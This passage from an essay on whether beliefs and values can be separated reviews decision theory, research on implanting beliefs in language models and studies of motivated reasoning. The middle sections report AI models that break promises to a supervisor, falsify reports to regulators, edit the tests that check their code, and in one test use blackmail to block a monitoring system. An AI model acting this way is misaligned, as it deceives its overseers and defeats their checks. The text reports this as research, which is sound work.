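This ambiguity also affects the impossibility result for merging. If we describe all the parties as having the same credences, they differ only in their utilities, and a weighted sum of those utilities, like Harsanyi's, can represent them all. But the merged agent may then value the same outcome differently in different states, as Critch's system does. Whether two parties disagree about facts or about values depends partly on an assumption we can't confirm from their choices.

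### Weaker uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a rival theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the key theorem. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, agents rank propositions instead of acts. The desirability V(A) of a proposition A measures how welcome the news would be that A is true. It is an average over the ways in which A could be true:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A and S)

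The sum runs over a set of possibilities S, exactly one of which is true. Savage's problem with prizes doesn't arise in the same form, because "£10 after a flood" and "£10 in a dry spring" are different propositions. But choices determine even less than before. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that preferences fix V only up to a "fractional linear" transformation, and that P can change with V.

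To see how this works, give a proposition that is certain to be true a desirability of 0, since it is no news at all. Now choose a number c and define

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cV(A))

V′(A) = V(A) / (1 + cV(A))

As long as 1 + cV(A) is positive for every proposition, P′ and V′ obey all the rules and rank every proposition as before. Suppose a flood has a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of −1, and a dry spring has a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1. With c = 0.5, the flood's probability becomes 0.25 and its desirability −2, while the dry spring's probability becomes 0.75 and its desirability 2/3. The agent could think floods and dry springs are equally likely and find floods as bad as dry springs are good, or think floods are a third as likely as dry springs and find them three times as bad as dry springs are good.

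Here the relative sizes of the gaps change too, so the agent's choices don't fully determine its desires either. This ambiguity would disappear if desirability had neither an upper nor a lower limit, but few people's hopes and fears are unlimited in both directions. Without those limits, any c other than 0 would make 1 + cV(A) negative for some proposition A.

### Agents who make mistakes

Savage and Jeffrey both assume a rational agent. The problem is harder when the agent makes mistakes, as Armstrong and Sören Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the agent's errors and biases. With a suitable planner, any reward function can explain any behaviour.

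The simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour may not be the right one. Suppose an operator keeps the gates shut all spring. The operator might be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what they did. They might want nothing and act from fixed habits. Or they might be perfectly irrational, wanting the gates open but always choosing the option they value least. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd explanations like these are among the simplest, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible account, with ordinary human wants and a list of human biases, needs more information and is likely to be more complicated.

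People often infer each other's wants correctly because they share assumptions about what people tend to want and which actions are mistakes. For instance, we usually treat regret as a sign that someone made an error, not that they got what they wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't make such assumptions unreasonable, but it means they have to come from somewhere other than observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity.

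### Desire as a belief about the good

Perhaps beliefs and desires are hard to separate because desires are a kind of belief. According to the "desire-as-belief" thesis, a rational person desires something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. If this were right, merging all of two people's beliefs, including those about what is good, would also merge their desires.

David Lewis argued in 1988 and 1996 that the thesis conflicts with decision theory. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson 2016) reconstructs the simpler of his two arguments. Let Å be the proposition that A is good, and measure desirability on a scale from 0 to 1.

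1. By the thesis, V(A) = P(Å).
2. Learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is. Bradley and Stefánsson call this premise Invariance.
3. The thesis still holds after the agent learns A, so the desirability of A is then P(Å | A).
4. Therefore P(Å) = P(Å | A), which means that A's goodness is probabilistically independent of its truth.

A rational agent can't guarantee this independence. Let A be the claim that the council will remove the dam, and suppose that A and Å are independent and each have a probability of 0.5. The agent then learns from a reliable source that at least one of them is true. This had a probability of 0.75, so the probability of Å rises to 0.5 / 0.75, or 2/3. But the news doesn't rule out any case in which A is true, so P(Å | A) is still 1/2. The equation in step 4 now fails, although the agent has only updated by the rules of probability. Hájek and Pettit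 report that the thesis also fails if strict equality is replaced with near-equality or proportionality.

Bradley and Stefánsson reject Invariance. In Jeffrey's theory, the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of A and not-A must equal the desirability of a certainty, which is neutral. As A becomes more probable, its desirability therefore approaches neutral. For example, someone nearly sure of surviving the day gains little from hearing that they will, though they would be devastated to hear that they won't.

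Lewis defended Invariance by considering possibilities so specific that they include every fact about what is good. In a possible world where pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer forever, the suffering counts as good, whatever we believe about pain in our own world. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this defence depends on propositions that describe their own goodness, which believers in the thesis need not accept.

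Another argument against the simple thesis, that an act's desirability equals the probability that it would be good, uses a case in which Ann and Bob fall out of a boat and may both drown. Their friend is about 95 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good, and equally sure about Bob, so by the thesis saving either has a desirability of 0.95. Saving both is about twice as desirable as saving one, so the probability that saving both would be good would have to be about 1.9, which is impossible because no probability can exceed 1. If six friends fell in, and saving all of them were six times as desirable as saving one, the friend could be at most one sixth confident that saving any particular one would be good.

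The thesis fails here because it treats goodness as all or nothing. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness:

V(A) = Σ i × P(A is good to degree i)

Saving both friends can then be good to degree 2. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this version is consistent with decision theory, provided the content of claims about value isn't fixed.

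Hájek and Pettit defend the simple thesis in a similar way, by letting the meaning of "A is good" depend on the agent's state of mind. Lewis's proof then no longer applies, because it requires Å to stay the same while the agent's credences change. Lewis anticipated this move and thought it too easy, because we can nearly always find some proposition with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit answer that several established theories of ethics already make goodness relative to the agent.

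Other replies target the decision theory. Byrne and Hájek argue in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* that the thesis may survive under causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they cause rather than by what they indicate. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, responds that versions of Lewis's argument also apply under some formulations of causal decision theory. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's proof relies on a demonstrably false assumption.

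Lewis's argument therefore doesn't show that values are independent of beliefs. Decision theory allows "good" to be objective or to mean something different for each person. If it is objective and people desire what they expect to be good, merging all their beliefs would make their terminal values converge. If its meaning varies, two people could agree on every fact about the river, agree that opening the gates would be "good" in one person's sense and "bad" in the other's, and still want opposite things.

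### Changing a belief by training

An experimenter who could set an agent's credences directly could distinguish the two descriptions of the homeowner. Suppose the experimenter gave both people a credence of 0.5 in a flood and changed nothing else. The person in the first description would still be indifferent between a bet that pays the prize in a dry spring and one that pays it after a flood. The person in the second would value those bets at 3.125 and 12.5, and so would strongly prefer the bet on a flood. The test works only if the new credence is known and the agent's values stay the same.

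Developers can attempt this with a language model, though nobody can do it cleanly to a person. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they train the model on generated texts set in a world where some claim is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start with a several-paragraph description of a world where, say, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another language model proposes types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, and ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. The researchers mix about 40,000 of these documents with as many ordinary web pages and train the model to predict the text, much as in its original training.

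Slocum and colleagues tested whether models merely repeated 24 implanted false claims. They asked whether a model used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told models that their training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. They compared the model's internal activity for implanted claims with its activity for claims it had learned normally. Models that received a claim only in their instructions used it but often abandoned it when challenged. Beliefs implanted through synthetic documents usually survived, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find errors in a text.

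### Contrastive belief updates

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, uses this technique to find out what a model is trying to achieve. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, which the paper calls "reward-seeking". Both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what people want.

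The researchers changed the model's beliefs about the grader and watched how its behaviour changed. They did not just state the grader's preference in the prompt, because the model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The results of teaching the model only about the grader were also ambiguous, because a model that learned that the grader likes a certain style of code might conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style to please them.

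Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model. One learned that the grader preferred a feature f and that another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. They measured how often each copy's work had the feature, and subtracted:

gap = rate of f when the grader wants it − rate of f when the other authority wants it

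A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed each version siding with the authority it had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

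They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Most of these tests used features of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less.

Another test concerned honesty. The model needed a restricted tool to finish a programming task, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool in order to get access. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

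| | Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The model was more likely to break a promise when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion. The odds were about twice as high at the early checkpoint and almost 70 times as high at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators. If the documents changed only beliefs, the late checkpoint's honesty was largely instrumental, since it depended on what the model thought the grader rewarded.

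The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward hack, or get high scores through loopholes. It had learned to edit the tests that checked its code. When the models chose between two ways of building lists in short programs, changing their beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the reward hacker's by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 points for the original and 15 for the reward hacker. Neither reward hacker had learned its loopholes from the documents, so their greater sensitivity suggests a general tendency to please graders.

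### Whether the documents changed only beliefs

One of Højmark and colleagues' own results casts doubt on their assumption that the documents change only the model's beliefs about the authorities. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its rate before the training. Learning that the grader rewards task completion no matter what should not, by itself, make a model keep more promises.

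Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty make promise-keeping more salient, whichever authority wants it. This would be like moving to a different row of Elga and Rayo's access table, where different considerations come to mind. The documents may also have changed the model's values by making it care more about honesty. Or the drop may be due to beliefs alone. If the early checkpoint already expected the grader to reward task completion, then the main thing it learned from one set of documents was that leadership wants honesty, and from the other that the grader wants it. A model that cared about both, but more about the grader, could then keep more promises after training on either set. Testing another set of documents that discussed honesty without saying who wanted it would help distinguish these explanations.

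The contrastive design offers some protection because both sets of documents discuss honesty and task completion and differ in who wants which. A general push towards honesty should therefore largely cancel out when we compare them, which makes the late checkpoint's very large gap hard to dismiss. The individual rates are less trustworthy, so we can't take 40% as the rate at which the early checkpoint would break promises if it merely came to believe that the grader rewards task completion.

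The training method may have made such side effects more likely. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on synthetic documents biases a model's internal activity towards their topic, and that mixing in unrelated text reduces this bias. Højmark and colleagues left such text out because in early trials their models could recall the implanted facts when asked but often ignored them while working.

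Developers also use this technique to change values. Anthropic trains its Claude models on synthetic documents consistent with its constitution, a statement of the character and conduct it wants from them, as one step in aligning them. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on texts that only discuss Claude's tendency to reward hack can make a model do it more or less often. Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid this by describing only what the authorities prefer, not how models behave, but they acknowledge that they did not broadly compare the original and retrained models on unrelated tasks.

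Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, give a more direct reason for caution. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers to find and fix flaws. The model then endorsed this view, even under hostile questioning. But it also became more willing to act against its developers' intentions in one test, where it could use blackmail to block a system for monitoring AI models. The documents had apparently affected more than the intended belief. (Other experiments have found misalignment after training on facts that a model disbelieves.)

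When Jose and Stastny then trained the model to reward hack, it became more misaligned than a reward-hacking model that had not been trained on the documents. But stating the same view in the prompt during training largely prevented misalignment. Documents did work as intended when they linked reward hacking to a style of moral reasoning that the model had not previously associated with it. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents create new associations more predictably than they override old ones. If so, the contrastive method is probably more reliable for quotation marks than for honesty, because a model has already learned a great deal about honesty.

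Even checking whether a model has acquired a belief can be difficult, because its values may influence its answers. Højmark and colleagues took the version of gpt-oss-120b that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership and taught it that EU law favoured one way of building lists and leadership favoured another. It answered questions about leadership's preference correctly 99% of the time, but questions about EU law only 31% of the time. In 33% of its answers about EU law, it mixed up the two preferences. In another 18%, it recalled both correctly, considered what leadership would want it to say, and gave leadership's preference instead. A copy trained on the EU documents alone answered almost perfectly, so the documents did not cause the errors.

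## How wishes affect beliefs: motivated reasoning in people

In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes lead them to believe the convenient answer, and they think the evidence led them to it. People also say what suits them while knowing better, much as the language model asked about EU law sometimes recalled the right answer before giving its leadership's preference. If nothing limited motivated reasoning, people with opposed values would end up with opposed world models, and sharing evidence would not bring them closer.

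### Building a case for a conclusion

Most later work starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goals in reasoning. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they consider most appropriate, while those with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods that seem most likely to produce it.

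Kunda argues that people can't simply decide to believe something. They try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and they adopt the belief only if they succeed. What they want to believe affects which memories, facts and rules of inference they use. A student who wants to do well may recall past successes more readily than failures, and work out a theory of why their personality suits academic work. The student doesn't notice that other memories would have supported the opposite conclusion.

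In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some people to think that extraversion helps students succeed and others to think that introversion does. When asked to recall their own behaviour, the second group recalled more introverted behaviour, and recalled it sooner. In a related experiment, extraverts and introverts both rated themselves as more extraverted when they believed extraversion was an advantage. But the extraverts always rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

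Other studies show similar limits to motivated reasoning. In a 1959 experiment, people who had agreed to describe a dull task as great fun later rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with −0.45 for people who had not. They had changed their minds about the task, but they still liked it far less than they had claimed. Heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine worsens a serious disease listed fewer strengths in the research than light drinkers did, but they still recognised which parts of the method were stronger and which were weaker.

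Later research supports some parts of this account better than others. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that people remember congenial information slightly better on average, though results vary widely between studies. People also tend to choose congenial reading, but they sometimes seek out opposing views to rebut them. Someone's memory and reading habits are therefore poor evidence of a directional goal. The clearest evidence comes from how people judge information, though researchers disagree about whether people apply different standards to unwelcome information or just examine it for longer.

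People are sometimes openly biased, without the illusion of objectivity that Kunda described. *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2021) describes a study about a groom whose evidence suggested a high chance of divorce. Participants agreed about what his evidence showed, yet judged him more justified in believing that the chance was zero than in believing that it was 70%. They thought he owed his marriage some optimism. Teaching such people to weigh evidence better might not change their beliefs, because they don't think evidence alone should settle the matter.

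### How a wish could steer a search

Kunda deliberately left open how the mind represents a motive. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes a mechanism in his essay *Valence & Beliefs*. He uses "valence" to mean a signal that marks a thought as good or bad and so leads the brain to keep or drop it.

In Byrnes's account, the brain learns its world model by predicting sensory input and correcting its errors. Wishes don't affect the corrections, so someone who hopes a wallet is full of cash but finds it empty believes that it is empty. But valence affects where people look, what they read and what they think about, and therefore the data from which the world model learns. People can't decide to believe that socialists are violent, but they can search for news stories about violent socialists, read the first fifty, and avoid thinking about how they chose the stories.

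Byrnes's toy model shows how this could happen within a single train of thought. Suppose someone wants to eat a coconut but doesn't know how to open it.

1. They keep the end of a plan in mind: "and then the coconut will be open".
2. The brain searches for a beginning that, together with this ending, makes a plausible story according to the world model.
3. The valence of a combined thought is roughly the sum of the valences of its parts. An open coconut is attractive, so every half-formed plan that includes it gets a positive contribution.
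4. The brain keeps thoughts with positive valence, so the search continues.

Now suppose that a designer is looking for flaws in a new widget. The ending, "and then the widget will fail", is unpleasant, so it makes every thought in the search less attractive. If the effort of thinking counts as −1, and the ending counts as +3 for the coconut and −3 for the widget, then each step of the search has a valence of +2 for the coconut and −4 for the widget. The designer stops at the first excuse, and so never finds any evidence of a flaw to reject. Companies avoid this by giving the job to a "red team" of other people, who want the widget to fail.

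Anxious people do the opposite and dwell on outcomes they don't want. A parent whose child is late may imagine an injury, an arrest and a murder. Byrnes attributes this to involuntary attention. He says anxiety, like a bad itch, restricts the thoughts that can occur, so the brain discards one frightening thought and produces another. This is plausible, but it gives the theory two mechanisms with opposite effects, so the theory makes a clear prediction only if we know in advance which one will be stronger.

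Byrnes also thinks that the brain uses valence to sort things into categories. A person who likes religion and dislikes Scientology may say that Scientology isn't really a religion. If so, two people can agree about everything a group does and still disagree about whether it is a cult, because their feelings helped to define the word. Their ontologies differ, and the difference comes from their values. (Byrnes relates this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality improves people's view of the others.)

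Byrnes offers examples rather than experiments, but his account agrees with a recent proposal discussed by Hutmacher and colleagues. According to this proposal, wishes influence how people select and process evidence but not the final step of updating their beliefs.

### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people with opposite views on capital punishment the same mixed evidence. From 151 Stanford students they chose 48 with firm opinions, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states and the other followed murder rates over time, and the psychologists varied which method went with which result. After reading criticisms of both studies and the replies to them,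 the students rated how well each study had been conducted, from −8 to 8.

In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
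| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

In both experiments, each side gave the better rating to the study that agreed with it. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. After reading both studies, students who supported capital punishment said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and those who opposed it said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. The researchers concluded that mixed evidence makes opposing sides disagree more.

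The ratings are solid evidence of biased assimilation, but the evidence for polarisation is much weaker. The 1979 experiment had no control group and relied on people's own reports of how their views had changed. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the evidence has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that individuals occasionally move from a moderate view to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence. Others move only from a neutral view to a moderate one, which is more like forming an opinion than becoming polarised.

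Even in the original experiment, students on both sides moved towards a study's result when they had read only the result. After reading that the death penalty deters murder, supporters moved 1.3 points towards capital punishment and opponents moved 0.4 points. Guess and Coppock later randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, and both sides again moved towards the evidence. These results suggest that people can learn from a study even when they rate it poorly.

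### Numeracy and political bias

In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, a 2013 study of 1,111 American adults, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested whether being good with numbers makes people less prone to motivated reasoning. It should if motivated reasoning is a failure of skill, but the researchers suspected that it makes people more prone. One citizen's belief about global warming has no noticeable effect on the climate, but that citizen can lose friends by disagreeing with their group. People who are good at reasoning may therefore use their skill to defend whatever their group believes.

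Each participant saw a table of results from an invented study and had to say what it showed. For some, the study tested a skin cream. Suppose that 200 patients who used the cream got better and 100 got worse, while 80 who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Patients did worse with the cream, since only 67% of its users got better, compared with 80% of the others. But someone could conclude that the cream works by noticing only that more of its users got better than got worse, or that 200 is more than 80. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both of these shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

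Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban, and in the other it was more likely to rise.

Overall, 59% of participants gave the wrong answer. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered correctly in the skin cream versions, and their politics made little difference. Only 57% of them answered correctly in the gun versions. The next table shows the study's regression estimates of the chance of a correct answer in the gun versions, for people one standard deviation to the left or right of the political average.

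| | Two numeracy questions right | Seven right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, data show crime falling | 41% | 72% |
| Right, data show crime falling | 25% | 20% |
| Left, data show crime rising | 33% | 46% |
| Right, data show crime rising | 55% | 86% |

The gap between left and right, averaged over the two versions, is about 20 percentage points among the less numerate and about 46 among the more numerate. Kahan and colleagues think numerate people accepted the shortcut's answer when they liked it and did the full calculation when they didn't.

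The finding that highly numerate people are more polarised has not held up well. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans a similar task about immigration. Participants' outlooks affected how they read the data, but the highly numerate were no more polarised than the rest. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study with its analysis fixed in advance, also failed to reproduce the original finding. Numeracy therefore may not make political bias worse, though none of these studies shows that it removes it.

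### The same pattern without any wish

Both liberals and conservatives show political bias when they judge information. In *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto and colleagues (2019) defend their meta-analysis (a statistical combination) of 51 experiments. In each experiment, liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information that favoured one side or the other. Both groups found it more convincing when it favoured their own side, and to a similar degree.

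The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that researchers may have picked topics on which both sides are equally biased. Ditto and colleagues replied that most of the experimenters weren't comparing the two sides, and that the topics included abortion, guns, immigration and taxes. They accepted that their result covers only one kind of bias and doesn't settle which side reasons better overall.

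Baron and Jost's other objection applies to nearly all the research on motivated reasoning. People on different sides of politics differ in their beliefs as well as their wishes, and even someone with no wishes should judge new information partly by what they already believe.

A small calculation shows how much this can explain. Two people read a study reporting that gun bans reduce crime. Neither cares whether they do. One starts with a credence of 0.9 that bans reduce crime, and the other starts with 0.1. Both think that the study is equally likely to be sound, in which case its result is correct, or worthless, in which case its result is a coin toss. If p is a reader's starting credence, Bayes's rule gives:

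P(sound | result) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.25)

The believer now gives the study a 64% chance of being sound, and the doubter gives it 17%. Yet both have become more confident in its conclusion, the believer going from 0.9 to 0.96 and the doubter from 0.1 to 0.25. A second study of the same kind with the opposite result would return them to 0.9 and 0.1, but each would still rate the study that agreed with them as more likely to be sound. This pattern is biased assimilation without polarisation, much as Guess and Coppock found.

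Trusting different sources can even polarise people who have no preference about the answer. Suppose two such people both start with a credence of 0.5 that bans reduce crime. They both read two newspaper reports, one that bans reduce crime and one that they don't. The first person gives the first report a 90% chance of being sound and the second a 10% chance, and the second person does the reverse. By the same rules, their credences become 0.94 and 0.06.

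Ditto and colleagues reply that they included only experiments in which people judged the information itself, such as the quality of a study's method. Bayes's rule specifies how to combine evidence with a prior belief, but not how to judge the quality of the evidence. If people judged evidence only by whether it agreed with their beliefs, no evidence could correct them. Ditto and colleagues also compare their experiments with those in which people give an essay a lower mark if they think a woman wrote it, which most people would call bias.

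The reply is convincing against people who judge a study only by its conclusion. It is less convincing against the two readers of the gun study, who treat the conclusion as one clue among several and can still learn from a study they distrust. Unlike an author's sex, which is no evidence of an essay's quality, a surprising result can be evidence that something went wrong. The readers would make a mistake only if they counted their prior belief twice. If the doubter first used it to lower the study's chance of being sound to 17%, and then updated as if that figure were an independent fact about the study, their credence would rise only to 0.13 instead of 0.25. Most experiments can't detect this mistake because they don't measure what people believed beforehand and how much they trusted the source.

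We could not detect some wishes even if we measured perfectly how people respond to evidence. If wanting something to be true always tripled the odds a person gave it, that person would respond to every piece of evidence exactly like someone without the wish who started with a more favourable prior. We could discover the wish only by learning where the prior came from, or by changing what the person wants.

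### Experiments that separate wishes from prior beliefs

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand criticized the standard experimental designs in 2020. Hutmacher and colleagues cite these criticisms but note that they don't rule out an effect of motives on reasoning. A better experiment has to change what people wish for without changing what they believe, or make their prior beliefs irrelevant to the right answer.

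In 1987, Kunda tried to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs, using an article claiming that caffeine is dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, although they presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine, and neither did women when the article described the danger as minor. The difference appeared only when the coffee drinkers had something serious to lose. However, the men and women may not have had similar beliefs, since women who drink a lot of coffee may have read more about its effects on women.

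The experiments on extraversion assigned the wish at random, which should prevent this problem. But they also gave people information that could change their beliefs without any wish. A student who already expects to succeed, and then learns that introverts succeed, has a reason to think they are more introverted than they had supposed.

Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured prior beliefs and wishes separately. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, participants said whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, and then judged the method of an invented study. Only some of them knew the study's result. Both prior beliefs and wishes contributed to bias. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that the two may still not be fully separate, since people may hold a prior belief only because they once wanted it to be true.

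In *The Fake News Effect*, the economist Michael Thaler reports an experiment designed to separate motivated reasoning from the effect of prior beliefs. Participants estimated politically charged figures, such as the effect of gun laws on crime, by giving their median, the number they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. They then read a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower than their median, and judged whether the message came from a source that always tells the truth or one that always lies. Since participants considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about its source. They still put more trust in messages that suited their politics. Different prior beliefs can't easily explain this result, provided that people reported their medians accurately.

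### Belief as a wager

If wishes do affect beliefs, we still need to know what they do to them. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, treats belief as an unconscious decision. The mind first works out how probable each hypothesis is by Bayes's rule. It then works out the expected value of accepting each one:

V(A) = Σ P(H | O) × V(A, H)

The sum runs over the hypotheses H that might be true, O is what the person has observed, and V(A, H) is the value of accepting hypothesis A if H is true. The person consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest total. The model resembles Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain, but Rigoli is describing what people do, not recommending it.

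In Rigoli's example, someone unconsciously assigns a probability of only 0.2 to the hypothesis that the climate is changing dramatically. Accepting this hypothesis is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting that climate change is a hoax has an expected value of 2, the person believes in climate change, with a confidence of 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. An oil executive, for whom wrongly accepting climate change would be expensive, might believe the opposite on the same evidence.

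This differs from ordinary wishful thinking because beliefs depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be, rather than on how pleasant the outcome would be. Fine weather is just as pleasant for someone who expected rain, so the pleasure adds the same amount to the value of either belief and favors neither. A simpler model, in which people give a higher prior probability to whatever they want, predicts optimism instead. Reviews have found mixed evidence for optimism, and Rigoli considers the evidence that beliefs depend on how bad a mistake would be more consistent.

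That evidence includes a 2009 experiment in which participants estimated the chance that a child eating apples in an orchard would pick a deadly one. They gave higher estimates if the child's father would hear their answer and could put up a fence than if he could do nothing. Rigoli interprets this as an effect of the stakes on beliefs. But participants who are advising the father may exaggerate the danger without believing the higher number.

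The formula can also fit many different results. For example, a dam operator who will be held responsible for lost water has a reason to believe that no flood is coming, while an operator who fears a disaster they could still prevent has a reason to believe that a flood is coming. To test the model, we would have to measure values independently of the beliefs they are supposed to explain.

Hutmacher and colleagues think motivated reasoning is real and has often been replicated, but that researchers still can't tell which motive or process is at work in a given case. They also doubt that experiments can settle when a bias is irrational, because the answer depends on which standard of rationality is used. It may be reasonable for one person to examine unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence, even if people in a society find it harder to agree when everyone does this.

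### How far evidence moves opposed beliefs

Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment measured beliefs about deterrence and support for the punishment separately, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The first number in each row of the table comes from people who read two reports that favoured neither side. The other numbers are the estimated effects of each report that favoured a side.

| | Average without evidence for either side | Effect of a study finding deterrence | Effect of a study finding no deterrence |
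|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals' belief in deterrence | 2.5 | +0.30 | −0.18 |
| Conservatives' belief in deterrence | 4.7 | +0.11 | −0.50 |
| Liberals' support for the death penalty | 2.2 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Conservatives' support for the death penalty | 5.9 | +0.01 | −0.26 |

The two groups started 2.2 points apart on a question of fact. Evidence moved both in the same direction, although the effect of +0.11 on conservatives is too small to distinguish from zero. Both shifts were small compared with the gap, so a single study would leave most of it.

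Support for the death penalty changed less than belief in deterrence did. If the groups differed in their support only because they differed about deterrence, each point of belief would account for about 1.7 points of support. A study that raised liberals' belief by 0.30 should then have raised their support by about 0.5, but the estimated effect was 0.01. Liberals' opposition must therefore rest largely on something else, such as a view about whether the state may kill. Their doubts about deterrence may follow from their opposition, or both may come from the people they trust. Beliefs can also influence values. Kunda describes a 1960 experiment in which researchers persuaded people that an event was likely, and those people came to find it more desirable.

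Policy preferences on the minimum wage were much easier to move. Guess and Coppock showed participants videos arguing for or against raising it, then asked what it should be. Among people who saw unrelated videos, Democrats wanted about $9.75 an hour and Republicans about $8.27. A full dose of arguments for a raise increased the preferred wage by about $1.51 among Democrats and $0.80 among Republicans, and a full dose of arguments against it lowered the figure by $1.38 and $1.05. A few minutes of argument therefore moved preferences by roughly half to all of the gap between the parties.

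## How people bring facts and feelings into line

Evaluative consistency is the tendency for people's factual judgments about a thing to line up with how good or bad they feel it is. Unlike motivated reasoning, it may not require a wish for a particular answer. Someone who comes to dislike a policy may start to doubt that it works, even if they have nothing to gain either way.

### Reversing a feeling under hypnosis

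If people judged policies by expected utility, they would first estimate a policy's effects, then consider how much those effects matter, and like or dislike the policy as a result. In 1960 the psychologist Milton Rosenberg tested the reverse by changing people's feelings directly and checking whether their beliefs changed too.

*Hypnotically Induced Attitude Change, and Foreign Word Acquisition* (Buechele, 1977) describes the design of Rosenberg's experiment. Rosenberg took 32 people who were easy to hypnotise, trained 11 of them to forget what he told them under hypnosis, and used the others as a waking control group. Everyone first rated how strongly they felt about 31 values, and how far various policies and groups would promote or block each one. Rosenberg then chose two of these topics for each person, one that mattered a lot to them and one that mattered little. He told the hypnotised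 people to reverse their feelings about both. For example, he would tell someone who disliked the idea of Black people moving into their neighbourhood to feel quite positively about it. He gave no reasons and did not mention the 31 values.

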